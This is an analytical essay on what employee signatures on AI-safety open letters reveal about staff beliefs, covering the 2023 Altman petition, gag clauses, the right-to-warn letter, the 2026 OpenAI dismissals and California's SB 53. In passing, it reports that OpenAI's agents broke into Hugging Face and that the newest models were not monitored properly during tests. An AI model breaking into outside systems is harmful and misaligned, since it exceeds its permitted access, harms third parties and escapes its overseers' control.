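Mowshowitz called xAI, which had merged with SpaceX, the only company "conspicuously missing". Its absence from the first-day list looks like strong evidence of indifference. If each employee of a 200-person company had a 1.9 per cent chance of signing, which was DeepMind's rate, the expected number of signatures would be about four and the chance of getting none would be roughly 2 per cent.

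That calculation treats each employee's decision as independent, but letters spread from person to person. An enthusiast inside a company forwards the text to friends, who forward it to theirs, so a company without such a person may produce no signatures. Microsoft employs more than 200,000 people and had at most a few signers, which doesn't show that nearly all of its employees think AI is safe.

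The organisers may have found it especially hard to get a first signer at xAI. Guidelight AI Standards, one of the nonprofits behind the statement, had earlier co-written a letter warning SpaceX's investors about xAI's safety record, according to a report posted by Encode AI. An xAI employee who recognised Guidelight's name could have seen the new statement as another move against the company. The organisers may also have had few friends there to ask.

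Many of the xAI employees most likely to sign had already left. Senior researchers were prominent among the signers at the other companies, and xAI had lost many of its own. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February that half of xAI's founding team had gone, including Jimmy Ba, who had led its research and safety work. At least six other researchers had also left within a few weeks. By March, Fortune (2026) was reporting that about a dozen senior engineers had left as well.

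The employees who stayed at xAI may have been afraid to sign. The Decoder, citing The Verge's reporting, quotes a description of life at the company: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." However many of them agreed with a letter, almost none may have been willing to sign it.

Signing may not have contradicted what Musk wanted, though. He had signed the pause letter in 2023, and in September 2026 he publicly backed Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development, saying "Dario is right" (Prior 2026, *Musk Backs Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*). Employees could not have known he would do this when the statement came out in July. Earlier in September, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace of development, even if it meant somewhat less growth (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The statement might have drawn quite different numbers of signatures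 if the organisers had published it in September.

xAI's lack of signatures is weak evidence about how worried its staff were. They may have been less worried than OpenAI's staff, but xAI also had very few possible signers, few contacts and a workplace that discouraged speaking out, so it could have had no signatures even if concern there matched that at OpenAI.

### Choosing an employer

One reason to expect real differences in belief between companies is that people choose where to work. According to a company profile by Inter Capital, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over its direction on AI safety. A researcher who shares their fears has a reason to apply there, while someone who finds those fears overblown may prefer a company that talks about them less. Economists call this "sorting".

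People have had plenty of time to sort themselves among the companies. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and more than 10,000 on LinkedIn by July 2026, so over nine in ten must have joined after November 2023. By then, applicants could already compare the companies' reputations. Employees can also switch companies, as Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024.

Pay, location and the work itself also matter, and some people move in the opposite direction. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he studied ways of monitoring models' reasoning. Jasmine Wang, whom Korbak and colleagues credit with coining the term "pacing", led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute before joining OpenAI. Both signed as OpenAI employees, so not all worried researchers go to Anthropic. OpenAI also needs safety researchers and can attract people who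 think the most useful place to work is wherever they see the greatest danger.

If people already worried about AI risk are much more likely to join Anthropic, its high signing rate reflects the people it recruits and does not show that working there makes people more worried. The figures would look the same whether Anthropic's staff had seen something alarming in Claude that OpenAI's staff had not seen in their own models, or both groups had seen identical evidence but held different views before they were hired. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to ask people about their risk beliefs when they joined and again a year or two later.

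When employees move between the three companies in Trask's table, the individual signing rates change but the combined rate does not. If 100 people who would sign anywhere moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI's rate would fall to about 2.4 per cent and Anthropic's would rise to about 11.4 per cent, while the combined rate would stay at 4.2 per cent. The combined rate still leaves out people who were worried enough to quit the industry or refuse to join it.

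## Pressure to sign: the 2023 petition to reinstate Sam Altman

Within a day in November 2023, 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed the petition for Sam Altman's return. Differences in recruitment, reach or job mix cannot explain the whole gap between a signing rate of 3 per cent and one of 97 per cent. How far the higher rate reflects agreement depends on how free people felt to refuse. Court testimony, press interviews and a detailed account by one of the few who refused give some evidence of this.

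### From Friday to Tuesday

The board dismissed Altman at about noon San Francisco time on Friday 17 November. It accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications" and gave no examples. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Brockman resigned a few hours later, as did three senior researchers. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four directors behind the decision, defended it at a staff meeting.

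Brockman later recalled in an interview with Farnam Street that by Saturday morning Altman's allies were at his house planning a backup company called Phoenix. Talks about reinstating Altman failed on Sunday, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as chief executive. Dozens of employees announced they were quitting. Around midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join his company, which was OpenAI's largest investor.

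The Information (2023) published that news at 12.17 am on Monday and its first item on the employees' letter at 6.49 am, so staff probably collected the early signatures overnight. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported about 500 signatures at first. Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* counted 738 signers among around 770 employees at 2.10 pm San Francisco time. The total was 747 by the end of the day, and 749 by Tuesday morning according to Wolfe (2023), in *OpenAI Basically Unionizes*. Altman got his job back late on Tuesday night.

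The signers wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They were angry about how the board had carried out the dismissal and about a remark they attributed to it, that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes their ultimatum that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft unless every director stepped down, two new independent directors joined the board, and Altman and Brockman returned. Signing did not require vouching for Altman's honesty or his record on safety.

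### Why they signed

Many employees liked Altman and wanted to keep working for him. The best evidence comes from people who risked something. Boris Power, the head of applied research, wrote that he had signed even though he would lose his research visa if he resigned, according to a Wired story reprinted by AIPressRoom. Other public statements are harder to classify. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern", in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, but someone indifferent to Altman could have made the same forecast about the company.

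The board's silence made it easier for employees to stay loyal to Altman. An employee told Wired on Monday that staff had received no further explanation and had heard little from the directors. Even Nadella, who led the company's main backer, testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour, according to Wired's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that staff had been told the company would collapse without Altman, Windows Central reported, so they were weighing that prediction against an accusation without details.

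They also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal was in its final stages. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell shares expected it to fail or to go ahead at a lower price. Fortune (2023) reported on Monday that the investors had not yet wired the money and called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The sale went ahead once he was back, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

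Business Insider interviewed current and former staff afterwards and estimated that pay typically started at $300,000 a year, plus $2 million in equity over four years, according to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) quotes one employee who admitted that Altman was "not the best CEO" but said "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. That person evidently signed, or approved of signing, without much faith in Altman. Long-serving employees had the most to gain from the sale, and the Washington Post, as summarised by The Daily Beast, noted their financial motive. Investors had similar interests, and Fortune's writer understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the petition.

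Employees could easily threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. Carrying out the threat would have been expensive, because Microsoft had offered only verbally to match their pay and was unlikely to compensate them for their lost shares. One current employee described Microsoft as the slowest of the big technology companies. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". The petition said only that signers "may choose to resign", which left them free to stay. Signing was therefore weaker evidence of commitment than resigning would have been, but the directors could not safely assume that everyone was bluffing.

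Some staff also signed under pressure. The Washington Post found people who described "intense peer pressure", as quoted in Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*. Some of them had posted on Blind, an anonymous forum that requires a work email address. Several of Business Insider's sources also reported pressure. Toner said that some employees who did not support Altman's return feared retaliation, because by then his return looked almost certain. These accounts show that the pressure existed, but nobody knows how many people felt it. Other evidence points towards enthusiasm. By one account, employees texted colleagues at two in the morning, begging anyone who could edit the shared document to add their names.

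### Thresholds and preference falsification

Employees could see who had signed, so each signature could affect the next person's decision. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this kind of dependence in a 1978 paper, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, using an imagined crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins.

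Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, two rioters are enough for the next person, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet a newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as peaceful apart from one vandal.

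Let F(k) be the number of people whose threshold is k or lower. When k people have joined, everyone counted in F(k) is willing to join, so the crowd grows until F(k) equals k. In the first crowd, F(k) is k + 1 until everyone has joined. In the second crowd, F(1) is 1, so growth stops at one person.

A signing threshold is likewise the number of other people who must have signed before a given person will. Two people can have the same threshold for opposite reasons. A supporter may be waiting for safety in numbers, while an opponent may give in once refusal becomes conspicuous. The economist Timur Kuran calls the opponent's behaviour preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure. Kuran used the idea to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months. Citizens had hidden their discontent,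 and each open protest made it safer for others to stop hiding theirs.

Preference falsification can therefore make a signature count too low as well as too high. Supporters who sign only after seeing a hundred names are expressing their real view, which they had hidden until then.

The table applies the model to four imaginary workforces of 770. In the first three, 23 people refuse to sign whatever happens.

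| Workforce | Who signs unprompted | Who follows | Final count | Share that agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager supporters | 747 supporters | Nobody | 747 | 97% |
| Cautious supporters | 100 supporters | 647 supporters, once they see 100 names | 747 | 97% |
| Pressured opponents | 400 supporters | 347 opponents, once they see 400 names | 747 | 52% |
| Pressured opponents, with one supporter on holiday | 399 supporters | Nobody | 399 | 52% |

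The first three workforces end with the same number of signatures, although almost half the signers in the third disagree with the petition. The fourth differs from the third only by one person's absence. A record of when each person signed would distinguish the eager workforce from the other two, but only a secret ballot would distinguish cautious supporters from pressured opponents.

Outsiders have neither for OpenAI. They first saw the list when it already had about 500 names, or two-thirds of the staff, so they could not observe the early signing, which would reveal most about thresholds. Nearly 250 more people signed after that. Some had been asleep, and the employee who spoke to Wired said more were signing "as they wake up". But these later signers also knew that most of their colleagues had already signed. If all the early signers were sincere and all the later ones reluctant, willing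 signers would still make up two-thirds of the company. The true figure was probably higher, although even the early signers faced some influence. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and Altman's first interim replacement, was on the list, and some employees will have signed because their managers had.

### What a running count does

A visible count of signatures reassures supporters, and it also makes not signing more revealing. Suppose 20 of OpenAI's 770 employees opposed the petition and would never sign. Anyone with a staff directory could work out whose names were missing, and as more people signed, each missing name would be more likely to belong to an opponent.

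| Names on the list | Names missing | Chance that a missing name is an opponent's |
|---|---|---|
| 505 | 265 | 8% |
| 738 | 32 | 63% |
| 747 | 23 | 87% |

On Monday morning, a person who had not signed could plausibly have lacked the time. By evening, the same person looked like an enemy of the returning chief executive, and signing was the safest option. In the earlier model's terms, the running count of signatures increased both *w*, the willingness of supporters to sign, and *f*, the share of those who disagreed but signed anyway.

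Each new signature on OpenAI's petition also made the threatened exodus more believable and staying behind less attractive, an effect that most open letters lack. Employees who thought the board was right could see that they might soon have worthless shares and work at a company that two-thirds of their colleagues had left. This gave them a practical reason to sign even if nobody pressured them, just as depositors who trust a bank still withdraw their money during a bank run because they expect everyone else to.

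In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz argues that many people signed to protect themselves, and notes that many who did not sign were gone within six months. Their departures do not prove that the company punished them, since people who distrusted Altman had their own reasons to leave. But an employee deciding that Monday could reasonably have feared punishment.

### Two researchers who doubted Altman

Sutskever had wanted Altman removed for about a year before the board acted, and wrote the directors a 52-page document about Altman's conduct. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the two had disagreed over how quickly to commercialise AI and how to reduce possible harm to the public, according to Fortune (2023). Yet on Monday morning Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions, and he signed the petition, which demanded that every director resign, including him. Brockman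 remembers the post as the moment that changed everything. The Irish Times reported that staff had been pressing Sutskever to switch sides.

Sutskever's later testimony shows that he had not changed his mind about Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records lawyers taking him through the document, including its screenshots, in October 2025. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, he said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. Republic World, which reported this, attributes his 2023 reversal to fear that the company would collapse, and quotes him telling the court, "I didn't want it to be destroyed."

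Sutskever seems to have ranked an OpenAI without Altman first, an OpenAI with Altman second and no OpenAI last. By Monday the first was no longer possible. His signature was probably an honest choice between the other two, but outsiders could not tell from it that he had preferred the first. Signing was only partly preference falsification, because he did want Altman back by then, but the text he signed condemned the board for a decision he had spent a year working towards.

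Murati had also shared her own concerns about Altman before the dismissal, and then signed the petition for his return. In video testimony for the same trial, she said that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The signers therefore included two of the people with the most direct knowledge of the complaints.

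Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's alignment work with Sutskever, publicly called on the board to resign but does not appear to have signed the petition. His name was missing when the list had 702 signers, and a colleague later named him as one of the two most senior people who did not sign. He resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his complaint about the company's safety culture. In posts quoted in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, he said he had disagreed with the company's leaders over priorities "for quite some time".

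The colleague was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on their team, who told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he had refused to sign "despite pressure". He too thought that the directors should probably resign, because they had lost the employees' trust, but he objected that the text did not call for an independent board. The signers had asked for two "lead independent directors" and suggested candidates, so he presumably wanted the whole board to be independent. When Patel guessed that about eight people had refused, Aschenbrenner agreed that there were not many. By Tuesday morning only 21 names were missing, and some of those people may have been away. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes, and he says that a company lawyer asked him what he had been doing during the board crisis.

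Other accounts from people who refused are scarce, partly because departing employees who criticised OpenAI could lose their shares under an agreement that Fortune (2024) describes. The list of signatories is another source of evidence. Ten people had written a 2023 OpenAI paper on using AI to explain the inner workings of language models, and nine of them still worked there. When 91 per cent of all staff had signed, only five of the nine had. The four who had not included Leike and Leo Gao. Gao later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If each of the nine had been as likely to sign as the average employee, the chance of four or more missing names would have been about half of 1 per cent. But colleagues influence one another, nine people are too few to represent everyone who worked on safety, and more than half of the nine had signed.

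### Whether staff trusted Altman on safety

One could read the petition as evidence that 97 per cent of staff, the people who knew the company best, did not believe that Altman endangered safety. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* makes a similar argument. It describes the crisis as a choice between slow, cautious development and a conventional start-up with valuable shares, and concludes that a vast majority of staff preferred the start-up.

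But the board had not asked employees to judge Altman's record on safety. Toner testified in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" for the firing, and that the problem was a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). Staff had signed the petition six months before they heard her allege, in May 2024, that he gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

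The options had also changed by Monday. Suppose an employee put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 8 per cent if OpenAI continued under a new chief executive, 10 per cent if Altman returned, and 12 per cent if he and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, outside the control of OpenAI's nonprofit board. On Friday that person would have backed the dismissal on safety grounds. By Monday the first option was gone, so the same person, with the same risk beliefs, would have signed the petition for the same reason.

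The petition is still some evidence of what employees believed about risk. People who were convinced that Altman's leadership made extinction much more likely, and that refusing to sign would help to keep him out, should have been willing to give up a share sale. At most 21 people refused, so hardly anyone at OpenAI both held those beliefs and was prepared to give up the sale for them. As the signers reported it, the directors' point about the mission was that losing the company might be better for humanity than keeping it. That view follows naturally from a strong enough fear of what the company was building, yet hundreds of employees signed a text that treated it as evidence of incompetence. Some will have skimmed the sentence or privately disagreed with it, but if many employees had been ready to sacrifice OpenAI for safety, the list of signers would probably have been shorter.

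None of this shows that the signers trusted Altman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that half of the company's AI safety staff had left within several months. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit, and one of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" (Goldman, 2025). An employee who already held that opinion in November 2023 would still have had reasons to sign, since they had shares to sell and colleagues were watching the list.

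## The risks of signing: gag clauses, anonymous names and dismissals

OpenAI's staff had reason to fear the consequences of not signing the petition for Altman. Employees who want to warn the public about their company usually fear that they will lose their jobs, shares or managers' trust if they sign. This fear discourages people who agree with a letter from signing it, and it may most deter those with the most alarming things to report. They often do safety work, and a manager can withdraw the access to confidential material that this work depends on.

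Worried people are also more likely to leave. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees think the danger is severe, and one in five of them would sign a letter saying so, giving it 20 signatures. If 40 of the 100 resign over the next year and only four of their replacements are as worried, a second letter would get about 13 signatures, although nobody has changed their mind. Strong fear can also make people more likely to sign, since someone who expects a catastrophe has more reason to accept the risks of speaking. Readers can't tell from the number of signatures alone which effect was larger.

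### What OpenAI's leavers had to sign

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose a lot of money if they criticised the company. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, read its exit agreement and found a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. In a passage that Futurism reproduced, Piper explained that leavers who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned). Piper thought these shares were probably worth millions of dollars.

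Former employees bound by the clause could not explain their silence, so an outsider who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that few had anything to criticise.

Pixel Envy's blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said that the provision should not have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. But a clause can silence people even if the company never enforces it. A former employee with $2 million in shares who saw a 10 per cent chance of enforcement would have faced an expected loss of $200,000 for speaking.

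OpenAI backed down within about a week. It told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed the agreement, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them.

### A right to warn

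Twelve days later, on 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not ban criticism of its handling of risk, or punish critics by interfering with benefits they have already earned.
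2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

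The signers qualified the fourth demand. They agreed that no one should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first.

All four demands concern freedom to speak, so a person could support them while thinking catastrophe unlikely. The signers described risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, and nobody had to say which worried them most. Some signers had a lot to lose, though, so their signatures are evidence of stronger conviction than the text required. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit agreement even though he expected to lose his shares by refusing.

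Six of the thirteen withheld their names, and the split between current and former staff is striking.

| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

Every signer who still worked at OpenAI was anonymous. The company's public response was mild, and a spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" in a statement quoted by Engadget, but the signers had to decide whether to give their names before they knew how the company would respond. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign openly, and the recent scandal over exit agreements had not involved DeepMind.

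Thirteen signatures are weak evidence of how many people agreed, but they are more useful as a record of who felt able to speak. Three of the signatories, William Saunders, Daniel Ziegler and Nanda, later appeared under their own names on the first-day list of *Pacing the Frontier*. Saunders and Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic by July 2026.

### When only leavers sign

The twelve people who asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2025 had all left the company. They argued that nonprofit control, which OpenAI's restructuring plan put in doubt, was essential to its mission. A current employee who joined them would have been opposing their own employer in court. The absence of current staff is therefore almost no evidence about how many of them agreed.

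A different court brief shows how much the risk of signing depends on whom the signers oppose. In March 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the US government. Fortune reported that they signed in a personal capacity. Although they were backing a commercial rival, they were not opposing their own employers, and Google's chief scientist had agreed to sign too.

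Former employees have a credibility problem too. Former OpenAI staff also signed an open letter to state attorneys general about the restructuring. According to Goldman, the group behind it later pointed out that none of the former employees who signed worked at Anthropic. The group evidently expected readers to suspect that people who had moved to a competitor were serving its interests. Some former employees may also hold grudges, and people who resign over safety are more worried than the average employee. Their letters are good evidence that some insiders were alarmed, but poor evidence of how common alarm was.

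### Anonymous names as a gauge of fear

The share of signers who withhold their names is a rough gauge of how risky signing feels. It was 46 per cent for the right-to-warn letter, about half for *We Will Not Be Divided* when Engadget counted, and 24 per cent for *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day.

We would expect this order if employees are more likely to sign anonymously when they fear their employer. The signers of the first two letters were pressing their own companies to accept limits. *Pacing the Frontier* made no requests of the signers' employers, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, OpenAI accepted that the world might one day need to pace AI development, so an OpenAI employee who signed was agreeing with the company.

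But the comparison between letters has several weaknesses. If two of the six anonymous signers of the right-to-warn letter had given their names, its anonymous share would have dropped to 31 per cent. Most of its signers were former staff, and four of the five current employees were anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier* had many famous signers, whose names were valuable to the organisers, and a name is less exposed among a thousand others than among thirteen. Signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* may have feared the Pentagon, which was threatening Anthropic at the time, more than they feared their managers. Engadget's count also dates from when the list was about half its final length.

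Comparing companies on the same letter removes some of these problems, because everyone had the same text and the same form.

| Employer | First-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier* | Anonymous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |

Google's high share of anonymous signers makes sense, since Google had not officially endorsed the statement. The other figures are harder to explain by fear. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders had signed, yet Anthropic's staff were more likely than OpenAI's to hide their names. Meta's chief executive had complained about rivals' talk of doom on the day of publication, but Meta's anonymous share was as low as OpenAI's, though that figure is based on only 11 people.

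One possible reason is that the gauge covers only people who signed. As signing gets riskier, some supporters who would have signed openly sign anonymously instead, and others who would have signed anonymously don't sign at all. The table illustrates this with 100 imaginary supporters.

| Perceived risk | Sign openly | Sign anonymously | Do not sign | Anonymous share of signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
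| Low | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Moderate | 10 | 10 | 80 | 50% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 97 | 33% |

A smaller share of signers were anonymous at OpenAI, where staff were most frightened, than at Anthropic, where they were moderately frightened. Nervous supporters at Anthropic may have signed anonymously while those at OpenAI did not sign at all. That would also help explain why OpenAI's signing rate was only a third of Anthropic's. Or Anthropic's staff may be more private. A low anonymous share is reassuring only if the signing rate is also high.

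Signing anonymously is less risky than signing by name, so an anonymous signature is weaker evidence of strong feeling. But it is better evidence of belief in one respect. Colleagues can't see who signed, so people are much less likely to sign something they don't believe just to please them, as some employees may have done with the petition to reinstate Altman.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

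On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). All three had signed *Pacing the Frontier* under their own names in July.

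Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, while METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He also said a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni was told he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

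OpenAI denied punishing the three researchers for their views, saying in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

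Korbak and colleagues published a four-page letter on 8 October to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that the way the company had handled and discussed their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They denied being the source of a press report about AI designs that are harder to monitor, arguing that it had damaged their own work. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep its safety researchers in open contact with outside experts. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations.

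Twenty House Democrats took up the case on 29 October, asking Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically. The lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests; signature counts do not include warnings of this kind.

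OpenAI has not published the details of what the three shared, and the only detailed account comes from the people it dismissed, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Neither side has publicly given their July signatures as a reason for the dismissals. The three make up less than 1 per cent of the OpenAI employees who signed.

The dismissals could still discourage future signers. Korbak and colleagues argued that staff could no longer tell which behaviour was acceptable, and an unclear rule deters even people who are not close to breaking it. Outside nonprofits helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, so an employee who wanted to help draft or circulate another such letter would probably have to talk to outside groups. After October, that could look much riskier than adding a name to a website.

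### Reading the next letter

In the earlier example, 60 per cent of OpenAI's staff agreed with a letter, half of the staff heard of it and 3.3 per cent signed. Suppose fewer insiders dared to circulate the next letter, so that only 40 per cent of staff heard of it, and only 7 per cent of the supporters who heard of it signed. The share of staff who signed would drop to 1.7 per cent, and a newspaper could report that worry at OpenAI had halved, even though the same share of staff agreed with the letter.

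The count could equally go up, because some employees may sign the next letter to protest the dismissals even if their view of AI risk has not changed. Either way, comparing a letter from 2027 with the July 2026 figures would reveal little about changes in belief unless the analyst could separate out the effect of the dismissals.

Individual signatures, on the other hand, may become more informative. Suppose that before the dismissals 10 per cent of supporters would sign a letter and 0.5 per cent of everyone else would, perhaps after skimming it. Supporters were then 20 times as likely to sign as other employees. If fear cuts those figures to 5 and 0.1 per cent, because casual signers drop out fastest, supporters become 50 times as likely to sign. A missing signature becomes even weaker evidence of disagreement. Before the dismissals, finding no signature would have lowered an observer's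 estimate that an employee agreed with the letter from 50 to 47 per cent. Afterwards, it would lower the estimate only to 49 per cent.

The share of signatories who stay anonymous offers a partial test of fear among staff. If staff of both companies can sign the next letter, an analyst can compare how the share has changed at each since July, when it was 18 per cent at OpenAI and 24 per cent at Anthropic. A large rise at OpenAI alone would suggest that its staff had become more afraid, while a rise at both would point to the letter itself or the political climate. If hardly anyone at OpenAI signed, its share would be useless, as in the high-risk row of the earlier table. Employees who have read that OpenAI examined personal phones may also doubt that an anonymous signature would stay anonymous.

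### What the law protects

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, passed SB 53 in September 2025, an AI safety law that protects some employees who report dangers. It meets part of what the right-to-warn signers had asked for.

| Demand in 2024 | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No ban on criticism | Companies may not use contracts to stop protected reports to the authorities; it does not mention public criticism |
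| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and share reports with officers and directors every quarter |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public | No explicit protection |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | No explicit protection |

The law's strongest protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law. According to the text on FindLaw, they may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than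 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Other employees may report violations of the law.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, criticises gaps in the law's protections. It is unclear exactly who counts as responsible for safety incidents, and courts could read the phrase to include anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. The law excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. An analysis for the California Assembly lists their removal among the changes to the bill. LawAI also notes that companies may be able to work out who sent an anonymous internal report, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try.

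The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. Lawsuits are a more serious threat. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge considering a temporary order against the company must also weigh the chilling effect on other employees.

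SB 53 almost certainly does not protect employees for signing an open letter. The law protects people who give particular recipients information about a serious danger or a violation, and a signer usually gives the public an opinion. *Pacing the Frontier* did ask the US government for help, but its signers disclosed no facts about any company. Employees who talk to an outside evaluator such as METR face a similar problem, because METR is not among the recipients the law names.

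Older laws may be more useful to signers. Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or to threaten dismissal to influence them. In 1979 the state's supreme court ruled that political activity includes promoting a cause. An employee dismissed for supporting a bill or petitioning the government would have a plausible case. Federal labour law also protects employees, though not supervisors, who act together over their working conditions. This protection fits a letter about gag clauses better than one about weapons or the pace of research.

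LawAI points out that the Californian protections cover only people whose employment contracts are under Californian law. Employees outside California, such as those at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, have to rely on other rules.

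## Signing with or against the employer: SB 1047 and company endorsements

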